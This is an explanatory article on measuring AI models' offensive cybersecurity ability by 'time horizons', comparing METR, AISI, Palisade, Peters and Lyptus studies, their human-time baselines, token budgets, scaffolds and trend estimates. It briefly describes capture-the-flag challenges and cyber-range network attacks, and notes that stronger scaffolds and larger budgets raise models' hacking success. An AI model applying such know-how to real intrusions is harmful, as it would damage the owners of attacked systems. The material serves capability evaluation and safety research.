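# Time Horizons for AI Hacking: How Long a Cyber Task Can AI Models Complete?

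## What a time horizon is, and how it reached hacking tasks

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Researchers expect a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure for software work in March 2025. By July 2025, two other studies had applied it to offensive cybersecurity, which involves finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has since used it to track the hacking ability of frontier models, the most capable models at any given date.

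### Why a percentage is hard to interpret

Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a model's score is the share it solves. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, the best models went from under 9% on apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 to 50% in 2025, where "apprentice" means less than a year of experience. These scores show that the models improved, but not which jobs they became able to do. The same models can also show different gains on different sets of tasks. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, the software engineer Sean Peters (2025) cited OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November. From the first model to the second, the score doubled from 40% to 80% on a benchmark of real software flaws and nearly tripled from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's internal hacking puzzles. Both ratios depend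 on how many easy and hard tasks each test includes.

METR's proposal started from similar complaints. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) object that benchmark tasks are often artificial, and that test-makers often pick tasks that current models fail, so a low score partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. They worry most about saturation. Models soon reach scores near 100% and stay there, and the next benchmark starts a new scale with no connection to the old one. No benchmark usefully compares GPT-2 (2019) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), because a test hard enough for the newer model would give the older one a zero.

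Kwa and colleagues instead sort tasks by how long people need for them. One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (a small program made of typed commands). A nine-minute task involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a trading program so that it runs thirty times faster. This puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. GPT-2 has a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes.

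The measure works only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This held fairly well across METR's 170 tasks, where models' average success fell steadily as human time rose. It holds less well for single tasks, since Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models. Peters defends the measure because it is easy to understand, though he does not present it as a judgment of risk. A policymaker who hears that models complete a six-minute hacking task half the time understands the claim at once, and can then ask when they will manage an hour or a day.

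### One result, read in full

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, "would succeed 80% of the time" at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes that the model has 2.5 million tokens per task and that the tasks resemble those in AISI's own suite. Changing the success rate, the number of tokens or the type of task would change the 16-minute figure.

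A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model on its own can only produce text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes, and returns their output so that it can choose its next command. Evaluators usually call the combination an agent. The loop runs until the agent submits an answer or uses up its tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* (2026) reported AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. AISI considers its own limit of 2.5 million tokens relatively low, but keeps it so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the resulting horizons are shorter than they would be with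 a higher limit.

The 80% success threshold is also a choice. With a 50% threshold, the same model would have a longer horizon on the same tasks, because models succeed less often as tasks get longer. AISI gets the 16-minute figure from a curve fitted to the model's results on tasks of all lengths, so the suite need not contain a task of exactly 16 minutes.

AISI computes its horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code) and web exploitation. AISI says these tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. Its horizons therefore don't predict how a model would do on a 16-minute task unlike these, such as talking an employee out of a password.

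### What a horizon does not mean

The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the time the model itself spends working. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) described AISI's figures as estimates of "how long AI systems can complete cybersecurity tasks autonomously". Even Peters, in his sample sentence for policymakers, wrote that models can "sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time", which sounds like a measure of how long the model runs.

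METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group keeps its current results, explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI model works on it. Difficulty is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. Some reports on AI hacking add to the confusion by giving machine running times. For example, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gave the hours that two OpenAI models ran before they took control of a simulated company network. Those hours are not a time horizon, and converting them into one would require knowing how long skilled people would need for the same network.

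A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures are therefore bad luck on a given attempt, and others come from tasks it cannot do at all. Even researchers blur this point. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) says that AI agents can "reliably solve" hacking challenges of an hour or less, but the claim rests on a 50% horizon, at which an agent fails as often as it succeeds.

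A time horizon also depends on which people the AI is compared with. METR has in mind a skilled person new to the task, such as a new hire or freelancer, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day's work by an employee who knows the project. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a set of predictions about AI and security, instead defines a "hacking horizon" by the time a top professional team of five would take, so a figure in hours on that definition is not directly comparable with one from AISI.

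Finally, a task counts as long only if each step depends on the results of earlier steps. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. By the same rule, checking ten thousand computers for one known weakness is a short task.

### The kinds of hacking task

The cyber studies use tasks of very different lengths. The shortest are command-line tasks, which take an expert seconds. The model reads a request in ordinary English, such as a request to list the largest files in a folder, and has to write the right command or choose it from four options. These tasks don't involve breaking into anything. Peters included them because older models can do almost nothing else and would have no measurable horizon without very short tasks.

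Most of the longer tasks are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are puzzles from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a unique string of characters, the flag, behind some weakness, and players submit it to prove they succeeded. For example, a player might receive a program that scrambles a message with a faulty copy of a well-known cipher, and have to spot the fault to read the message. Competitions for school pupils set puzzles that take minutes, while the hardest challenge in Peters's collection took the fastest team in the original competition 25 hours. CTFs are convenient for evaluators because a computer can check a flag without judging the quality of the work, but every challenge was designed to have a solution.

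Reproducing a known vulnerability is a more realistic task. Researchers have published many flaws in real programs, so an evaluator can give the model an old version of one of these programs, describe the flaw, and ask the model to trigger it. The model doesn't discover a new flaw, but it has to find its way through a large body of code that wasn't written as a puzzle. In November 2025, Peters announced that he and Jack Payne would add such tasks, because all his long tasks until then had come from competitions.

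The largest tasks are network attacks of many steps, which evaluators stage in a simulated computer network called a cyber range. In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, the model starts with a foothold in a fictional company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. One paper by AISI estimates that a person would need 14 hours, while The Decoder reports about 20. The gap suggests how uncertain estimates of human time become for tasks this long. When AISI published its horizons in May 2026, it had only two ranges, too few for the calculation, so its horizons come from the narrow suite alone.

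### From software to hacking

METR's own suite contains some cybersecurity tasks among the software and machine-learning ones. But METR expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, so researchers have to measure a model's hacking horizon directly rather than infer it from its software horizon.

Every study measures time horizons in the same way. Researchers collect tasks ranging from very short to very long and find a human time for each, meaning how long it takes a person, by timing experts, asking experts for an estimate, or looking up how fast competitors solved it. They run the model on every task, preferably several times, inside a scaffold and under a token budget or other limit, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. They fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at each human time, and read off the time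 at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. If the model solves nearly all the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the data and the horizon becomes a guess. Researchers then plot the horizons of a series of models against their release dates and draw a trend line, which gives the doubling time, the number of months in which the horizon doubles.

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, was the first to do this for hacking. In May 2025, Petrov and Volkov used data from a public competition with more than 8,000 human teams and reported that AI agents had a 50% horizon of about one hour, measured in a median participant's time. In July 2025, Peters ran models from 2019 to mid-2025 on five sets of tasks in a self-funded study and found a horizon of six minutes for the best model. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% horizon on its own cyber tasks had risen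 from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. In spring 2026, the safety firm Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks, found a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In May 2026, AISI published its 80% horizons and reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all the longest tasks in its suite.

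The two earliest figures, published in May and July 2025, differ by a factor of ten because the studies used different methods. Palisade's agents came from teams competing for prizes, one of which had spent about 500 hours building its scaffold, whereas Peters gave each model a single attempt per task and, on the competition puzzles, at most 25 tool calls. The studies also measured human times differently. Palisade used the median participant's time from first opening the challenge to submitting the flag. Peters used the fastest team's time for his hardest tasks and, for most of the others, an estimate he made with an AI model's help. The world's best competitors finish sooner than the professionals METR hired, so the same puzzle counts as a shorter task. He suspected that this was a large part of why his six-minute horizon was only a tenth of METR's horizon for software.

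## Where the human times of hacking tasks come from

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. If a hacking puzzle takes a professional two hours but researchers record it as one, every model that solves it gets credit for a one-hour task. Timing skilled people is slow and expensive, so for many tasks the cyber studies have instead used winning times from hacking competitions, estimates by experts, or estimates that a researcher makes with the help of an AI model.

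### First-solve times

Competitions produce human times as a by-product, because the organisers' software logs when each team submits each flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions and labels each with its first-solve time, the time the first human team needed to solve it during the event. The times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In one of the harder challenges, which Peters describes, a server stores its list of known keys in a compressed form that can cause it to mistake one key for another. To get administrator access, the player has to send an input that makes the server treat a key it has never received as a known one. The fastest team took about seven and a half hours.

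These times put the challenges in roughly the right order of difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, most attempts at challenges with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less succeeded, and no model solved a longer one without hints. But the same pattern would have appeared if every time had been five times as long, so it is little evidence that an 11-minute challenge would take a working professional 11 minutes.

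A challenge's first-solve time almost certainly depends on how many teams compete, because it is the best result in the field. Suppose half of all teams can solve a challenge within an hour, and one in six can solve it within half an hour. If solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 500 teams would typically finish in seven or eight minutes, and the fastest of 4,500 in about five. Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for the competition that supplied 17 of Cybench's challenges and a little over 500 for the one that supplied two. Two equally hard challenges could therefore get different human times because one appeared at a bigger event.

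The winners also tend to know the tricks already. A few human teams kept pace with the AI agents at AI vs. Humans, a competition Palisade ran in March 2025. When Petrov and Volkov asked them how, the players credited years of competing and familiarity with the standard techniques for such puzzles. The solution to the key-server challenge above uses a pair of inputs that other people had already published, so a player who remembered them would have had a long head start.

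Other errors come from the way teams work. Several members may work on one challenge together, so an hour on the clock can represent several hours of labour. A team may also finish other challenges first, so the clock runs while nobody is working on this one. Peters acknowledges both possibilities but still considers first-solve times a useful proxy. The figure of 24 hours and 54 minutes therefore doesn't show how long the winning team actually worked.

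In the comments on *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, the copy of his study on the forum LessWrong, Peters added that the problem also affected tasks outside Cybench, because he had used the Cybench times as his main anchor when estimating the length of other puzzles. Only 40 of his 552 tasks had first-solve times, but he used those times to set the scale of his estimates for another 150.

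### Timed experts

The direct method is to pay skilled people to do the tasks and time them. Kwa and colleagues did this for METR's software tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The people they timed had about five years of relevant experience on average. However, 21 of the 169 tasks in their count have only a researcher's estimate of the human time.

The human time of a task in METR's data is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. This is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow person doesn't dominate it. Failed attempts are left out because they have no completion time and show only that the task takes that person longer than they spent. Leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are for the group as a whole, which makes the models' horizons look shorter too. For example, if three people try a task and one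 finishes in an hour, another finishes in two hours, and the third gives up, the recorded human time is about 1.4 hours. If the third person would have needed eight hours, the figure for all three would have been about 2.5 hours.

This error grows with task length. On METR's shortest tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, so few failures were left out. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 succeeded, so the human times there come from the successful half, roughly, of the attempts.

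Among the cyber studies, AISI relies most on timed experts. It timed people on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite, but it has few such baselines for its six longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, which matter most for the horizons of the newest models. A time based on one or two people depends heavily on who they were, and AISI notes that other experts could have been faster or slower. It still uses baselines because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

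### Estimates by experts and with AI help

When nobody has been timed on a task, an expert can estimate how long it would take. AISI uses expert estimates for the tasks without timings, somewhat under two thirds of its suite, and warns that they could be too high or too low. It fits one curve to the timed and estimated tasks together, so if the experts tend to guess low, the error would affect most of the tasks behind the curve.

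The Lyptus study seems to rest on a mixture of estimates and measurements. In November 2025, while the study was still being planned, Peters wrote that he and Jack Payne would pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where these existed. Lyptus Research then expanded the plan, advertising paid part-time work in *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*. The notice asked security professionals to contribute "real-world time data" and offered them tasks matched to their skills. Matching tends to shorten the recorded times, because a specialist in one kind of flaw will usually be quicker at it than a security professional picked at random.

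On *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the Manifund page for one of the study's grants, Peters put payments to the ten participating professionals at about $10,000, out of roughly $70,000 for the whole project. Clark, in *Import AI 452*, describes the times of the study's 291 tasks as estimates "calibrated" by these professionals. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $10,000 would cover 100 hours of work, about a twenty-fifth of what METR collected for fewer tasks. Since some of the Lyptus tasks take several hours each, most of the 291 times are probably estimates that the professionals checked or adjusted. This is still a clear improvement on the first study, which involved no security professionals.

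In that first study, Peters had hoped to collect submission times from the websites of old competitions, but most of the pages had disappeared, and the researchers behind the datasets did not answer his messages. So he estimated times for a few tasks by hand as anchors, asked the AI model Claude 4 Opus to estimate a batch of others, reviewed its answers, and repeated the process. He used this method for 312 of his 552 tasks. For another 200, all very short commands, he timed himself on some and estimated the rest.

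Peters is not a security professional, and he reports that he relied more on the AI as the tasks grew longer and more complex. His estimates are therefore weakest for the longest tasks, where he was least able to correct the AI. The estimates may also be somewhat circular. An AI model might estimate that a puzzle is quick because similar puzzles are common in its training text, which would also make the puzzle easy for other AI models. The time scale would then partly measure how easy tasks are for AI, and the curves would fit better than they should.

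### The task sets compared

The four cyber studies combine these sources in different ways.

| Study | Tasks | Human times |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov (Palisade) | 62 challenges from one public competition | Competitors' times, from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag |
| Peters | 552 tasks from five datasets, the longest 25 hours | First-solve times for 40, AI-aided estimates for 312, his own estimates for 200 |
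| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks from seven benchmarks | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals |
| AISI | Narrow cyber suite, longest task 12 hours | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest |

Peters's collection has 552 tasks, but few of them are long. CyBashBench, which he wrote himself, and NL2Bash, an existing set of requests to translate into commands, account for 362 of the tasks, and none of these takes a person more than four minutes. All the tasks longer than ten minutes come from two sets of competition puzzles, which have 90 tasks between them. He also found that some tasks in the existing benchmarks were impossible to solve as supplied, so he had to do a lot of repair work.

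The Lyptus study reused all five datasets and added two collections of known flaws in real software. CVE-Bench requires the model to exploit weaknesses in web applications, and CyberGym requires it to trigger errors in how programs handle memory. The total number of tasks still fell from 552 to 291, so the group must have left out many of the earlier ones. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, gives the range of human times for each benchmark. These ranges can be compared with those in Peters's first study, though the summary may contain errors.

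| Dataset | Tasks in the first study | Range in the first study | Range in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (school level) | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university level) | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
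| Cybench (professional level) | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | none | none | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | none | none | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

For the two sets of short commands, the shortest and longest times both rose, the longest by more. For the competition puzzles, the shortest times changed most. The quickest Cybench challenge went from two minutes to 37, and the quickest school-level puzzle from ten seconds to four and a half minutes. The longest school-level time rose only about fourfold, the longest university-level time hardly changed, and the longest Cybench time fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Some of this must come from the choice of tasks, since dropping the easiest and hardest puzzles would narrow a range even if no estimate changed. But the direction of the changes is what one would expect from first-solve times. Nearly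 every team tries the easy challenges, so the first-solve time is the fastest from a very large group and far too short for a normal professional. Few teams solve the hardest ones, and their times may include hours when nobody was working.

The re-timing also affects the comparison between the two studies' headline results. Peters's best models came out in spring 2025 and had a horizon of six minutes. At the five-month doubling time he measured, models released in early 2026 should have reached about 25 minutes. The Lyptus study found roughly three hours, more than seven times as much. The models had different budgets and partly different tasks, and progress may have sped up, so the human times can't explain the whole gap, though they probably explain a good part of it.

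### Whose time counts

Measuring how long people take on a hacking task requires choosing which people to time. Palisade's data from Cyber Apocalypse, a public competition that the company Hack The Box runs every year, are useful here because so many people took part. According to Petrov and Volkov, 8,129 teams with 18,369 players registered, ranging from casual players to professionals. This let the researchers choose their human reference group after the event, counting only teams above a certain place on the leaderboard as experts. The best AI agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th.

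Petrov and Volkov's headline figure is a horizon of about one hour, but it is not entirely clear which humans this describes. They attribute it to a median participant in the abstract and main text, but to the top 1% of human teams in the caption of the graph behind it. Both could be right if the figure is the median time within that top group, though a reader of the abstract would picture a much more ordinary player. When they vary the share of teams that count as experts, they find that the estimates "maintain a similar order of magnitude", but the one-hour figure is the only one they state in words. Estimates of a similar order of magnitude can still differ several-fold between reference groups, which is as large as many of the differences between AI models that these studies try to detect.

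Selection affects the competition data as well. Only 3,994 of the registered teams solved anything, and a challenge has a human time only for the players who submitted its flag. Fewer and stronger players solve the hard challenges, so the median time on those challenges understates how long a typical player would need. Recorded times can also be too long, because the clock keeps running once a player has opened a challenge. Over a competition of several days, they can include meals, sleep and work on other puzzles.

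Kwa and colleagues measured how much the reference group matters for software tasks by comparing how long different people needed for a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times and worse than one would predict from the maintainers'. If the researchers had timed the maintainers instead, the same agent with the same results would have a horizon 5 to 18 times shorter. In hacking, there may be a similar kind of gap between a veteran competitor and a professional who is new to a type of puzzle, although the cyber studies discussed here don't measure it.

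At the other end of the skill range, some people have no completion time to record because they can't solve the task at all. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the harder competition challenges were very difficult for both novices and technically skilled participants, and that some were out of reach for both groups even with 2025 chatbots. A time horizon compares a model with people who have the relevant skill, so it can't measure how much the model helps someone who lacks it.

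### What an error does to the horizon and to the trend

The model that Kwa and colleagues fit shows why some of these errors matter much more than others. In it, an agent's chance of success on a task depends on log *h* − log *t*, where *h* is the agent's horizon and *t* is the task's human time. If every human time in a study is twice as long as it should be, correcting the times lowers every log *t* by log 2. The agent's successes haven't changed, so the fitted log *h* also falls by log 2, which halves the horizon. The steepness of the curve stays the same.

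The doubling time also stays the same. If two models released a year apart have horizons of 30 minutes and two hours, the horizon has doubled twice in twelve months, so the doubling time is six months. Halving all the human times changes the horizons to 15 minutes and one hour, which is still two doublings in twelve months.

A uniform error leaves the slope of the trend unchanged but shifts the dates, so it matters for predicting when models will manage a full day's hacking work. If the true horizons are half of what a study reports, models reach any given task length one doubling time later than the trend line shows. A tenfold error, the size of the gap Peters found between hacking and software, shifts the dates by 3.3 doubling times, or about 17 months at his pace of five months per doubling.

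Errors that affect only some tasks also change the slope. Suppose all tasks under an hour have correct times, but researchers recorded every longer task at half its true length. The earlier model in the example keeps its 30-minute horizon. The later one, whose true horizon is two hours, now seems to have a horizon of about one hour, though the exact figure depends on the other tasks in the suite because the curve uses all of them. The fourfold rise becomes twofold, and the doubling time goes from six months to about twelve. Leaving out the people who failed biases the trend in the same direction, since failures are most common on long tasks.

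A more gradual distortion does less harm. Suppose the recorded time, in minutes, is the true time raised to the power 0.9. A one-minute task is then recorded correctly, while a ten-hour task is recorded as a little over five hours, an error of nearly a factor of two. Every step on the logarithmic scale shrinks by a tenth, so a true doubling time of five months appears as about five and a half months. The effect is fairly small because the error is spread over more than nine doublings.

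If the human times are too low mainly for the short tasks, progress looks faster than it is. This may have happened when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes whose human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One explanation they suggest is that contractors would need longer than the estimates, especially for the easier tasks.

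First-solve times could distort a hacking trend in the same way. They rise about 750-fold from the easiest Cybench challenge to the hardest, or nine and a half doublings. In the unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, the professionals' times for Cybench rise about tenfold, or a little over three doublings. If the two ranges described the same challenges, a model that improved from the bottom of the benchmark to the top would show almost three times as many doublings with first-solve times as with the professionals' times. The real difference is smaller, by an unknown amount, because of how the tasks were selected. The effect on the overall trend would be weaker still, because Cybench is only one part of each collection.

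Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. The same reasoning applies to errors in human times, as long as the errors are similar across the range of task lengths. AISI's data is weakest for the longest tasks, where the newest models' horizons depend on six tasks that few experts were timed on. An error in those times would change the most recent part of the trend but barely affect the older models' horizons.

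Even if the human times are accurate, equal steps in human time might not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty for AI. They found that the relation was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Peters's six-minute horizon for hacking is in the flat part of the range. If hacking tasks behave like software tasks, which these data can't show, a small gain in ability could have raised the next models'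 horizon from six minutes to half an hour.

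## Running the models: attempts, tools and token budgets

A time horizon also depends on how researchers ran the model, because that has a good deal of influence on which tasks it solves. A model that fails a six-hour puzzle after 25 commands might have solved it if it had been allowed 500.

### From a task to a pass or a fail

Peters used a simple version of the procedure in his first study. For each competition puzzle, he started a container, an isolated environment where the model could run commands without harming the computer outside it. For the Cybench challenges, the container ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. He used a ready-made scaffold from Inspect, AISI's framework for running evaluations. The scaffold followed a common pattern called ReAct, in which the model reasons about its next move before each tool call, typically a command to run.

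The model could make up to 15 tool calls on a school-level puzzle and 25 on a university-level or professional one. Peters recorded a success if it submitted the right flag within the limit and a failure otherwise, even if it had found the weakness but run out of calls before exploiting it.

The short command-line tasks have no flag, and several commands can do the same job. Peters therefore had OpenAI's o4-mini judge whether the model's command would have the same effect as a correct one, and he warns that this grader may sometimes be wrong. But o4-mini was also one of the models he was testing, and it had a slightly longer horizon than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He found no obvious grading errors in the logs and attributed the odd ranking to chance, though it could also have come from a mild bias in o4-mini's grading toward commands written in its own style.

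Some results didn't come from full runs. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a piece of text, so Peters gave them worked examples for the command-line tasks and assumed a score of zero on every competition puzzle. That assumption is probably right, since much later models still fail many of these puzzles.

Chance matters a lot when each model gets only one attempt per puzzle. A model with an even chance on each of 40 puzzles will solve 20 on average, but it could easily solve anywhere from 14 to 26. With five attempts per puzzle, its average score across the five would usually fall between about 17 and 23. Peters planned three to five attempts per task for the follow-up that became the Lyptus study. AISI researchers used five in McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of how token budgets affect test scores.

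Evaluators also have to decide what happens after a wrong answer. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model learned whether it had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. On five benchmarks outside hacking, they found that letting models submit again raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first submission. They couldn't make this comparison for hacking, where the effect is probably smaller because a flag is usually too long to guess.

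### Comparing the limits

Peters limited models to 25 commands, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task and AISI allows 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues count every token the model reads or writes, and a model in a scaffold rereads the whole transcript before each new command. If each command and its output add 1,000 tokens to the transcript, the total reaches about 300,000 tokens after 25 commands and 2.5 million after about 70. By this rough estimate, Peters gave his models about an eighth of AISI's budget.

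Even AISI's budget is small for a hard task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments by the institute and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each one pass through the loop. AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of the transcript, to fit such long runs into a model's limited working memory.

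AISI keeps the lower cap when it calculates horizons partly so that results stay comparable over time. The cap also lets it calculate a horizon for the newest models. Without the cap, they solve so many of the tasks that their success rate doesn't show the drop needed to estimate one. AISI admits that recent models gain most from higher limits, so the cap understates their horizons most.

That admission weakens the argument that the cap makes models comparable. A cap that lowers an older model's score a little and a newer model's a lot tests both under the same conditions, but it hides part of the difference between them. A more practical reason for the cap is that AISI needs it to calculate a horizon at all. AISI is lowering the models' scores because its tasks are too easy for them, and harder tasks would solve the same problem without limiting the models.

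Scaffolds also vary. Peters listed tests of stronger ones, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, only as a stretch goal for the follow-up. The researchers at AISI and Irregular say they can't precisely separate the model's contribution to success on long runs from the scaffold's. A horizon measured with a simple scaffold is best read as a lower bound, since an attacker could build a better one.

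### What a larger budget buys

The Lyptus researchers tested how the token budget affected one model, GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. The researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating progress.

The gain may not come entirely from the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to tasks the model had failed. Solved tasks therefore stayed solved, and retrying the failed ones could only add successes, even without extra tokens.

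How many more tasks a second attempt solves depends on why the first one failed. If a model solves tasks half the time and every failure is bad luck, a second attempt with the same budget would solve half of the failed tasks and raise success to 75%, but it would add nothing if every failure came from a task beyond the model's ability. METR's results for GPT-5 on software tasks suggest something in between, since the model always solved roughly a third of the tasks, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it has an even chance on each task in that last third, a second attempt raises success from 50% to about 58%.

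Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. An eight-point gain in success rate would then lengthen the 50% horizon by about half, from 3.1 hours to roughly 4.6. The additional tokens would account for the remaining increase, which is a little more than a doubling. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the retry explains a noticeable part of the rise and the larger token budget explains most of it.

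AISI's later measurements avoid the problem. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. An attempt that succeeds after eight million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2.5 million and as a success at ten million. Scores at every budget come from the same attempts, so no task gets extra tries. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses token cut-offs of this kind to calculate horizons. The 80% horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million.

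In that result, 20 times the tokens gave six times the horizon. If GPT-5.3 Codex gained at the same rate, five times the tokens would raise its horizon from 3.1 hours to about eight, which is less than the Lyptus figure of 10.5 hours. The gap is consistent with the retry having inflated the Lyptus figure somewhat, though the two studies used different tasks and success thresholds.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its tasks, so there is no obvious budget at which to stop. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, they counted a model as still improving if it gained as little as one percentage point for every tenfold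 increase in tokens, so some may have had little left to gain.

Older models gained less from larger token budgets. AISI reports that, until about November 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results because many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. Newer models recover more often, and McFadyen and colleagues found that they solve harder tasks, solve them more consistently, and use fewer tokens on the hacking tasks they can solve.

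Token budgets affect the trend in horizons as well as the individual horizons. For models released over roughly the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. At the current frontier, the larger budget raised the horizon from about two hours to 14, which is longer than the longest task in the suite, at 12 hours.

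### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

A low token cap hurts results most on the longest tasks. AISI compared human completion time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, even for the most efficient agent. In an extreme case, no model completed the simulated company network "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

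When a model fails a long task under a token cap, researchers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or needed more tokens. Under AISI's 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

The same six tasks also show that human time only loosely predicts token use. By AISI's rule of thumb, an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, yet GPT-5.5 finished five tasks of at least eight hours with no more than 2.5 million each, and Claude Mythos Preview finished all six. AISI notes that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that models may need fewer tokens as they improve. A cap that was too tight for 2025 models may restrict later models less, at least on tasks of this length.

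Cost is the main reason to keep some cap on tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. At $10 each, five attempts at each of Lyptus's 291 tasks would cost close to $15,000 per model, about a fifth of the whole project's budget. The shortest tasks would cost far less than the average, though.

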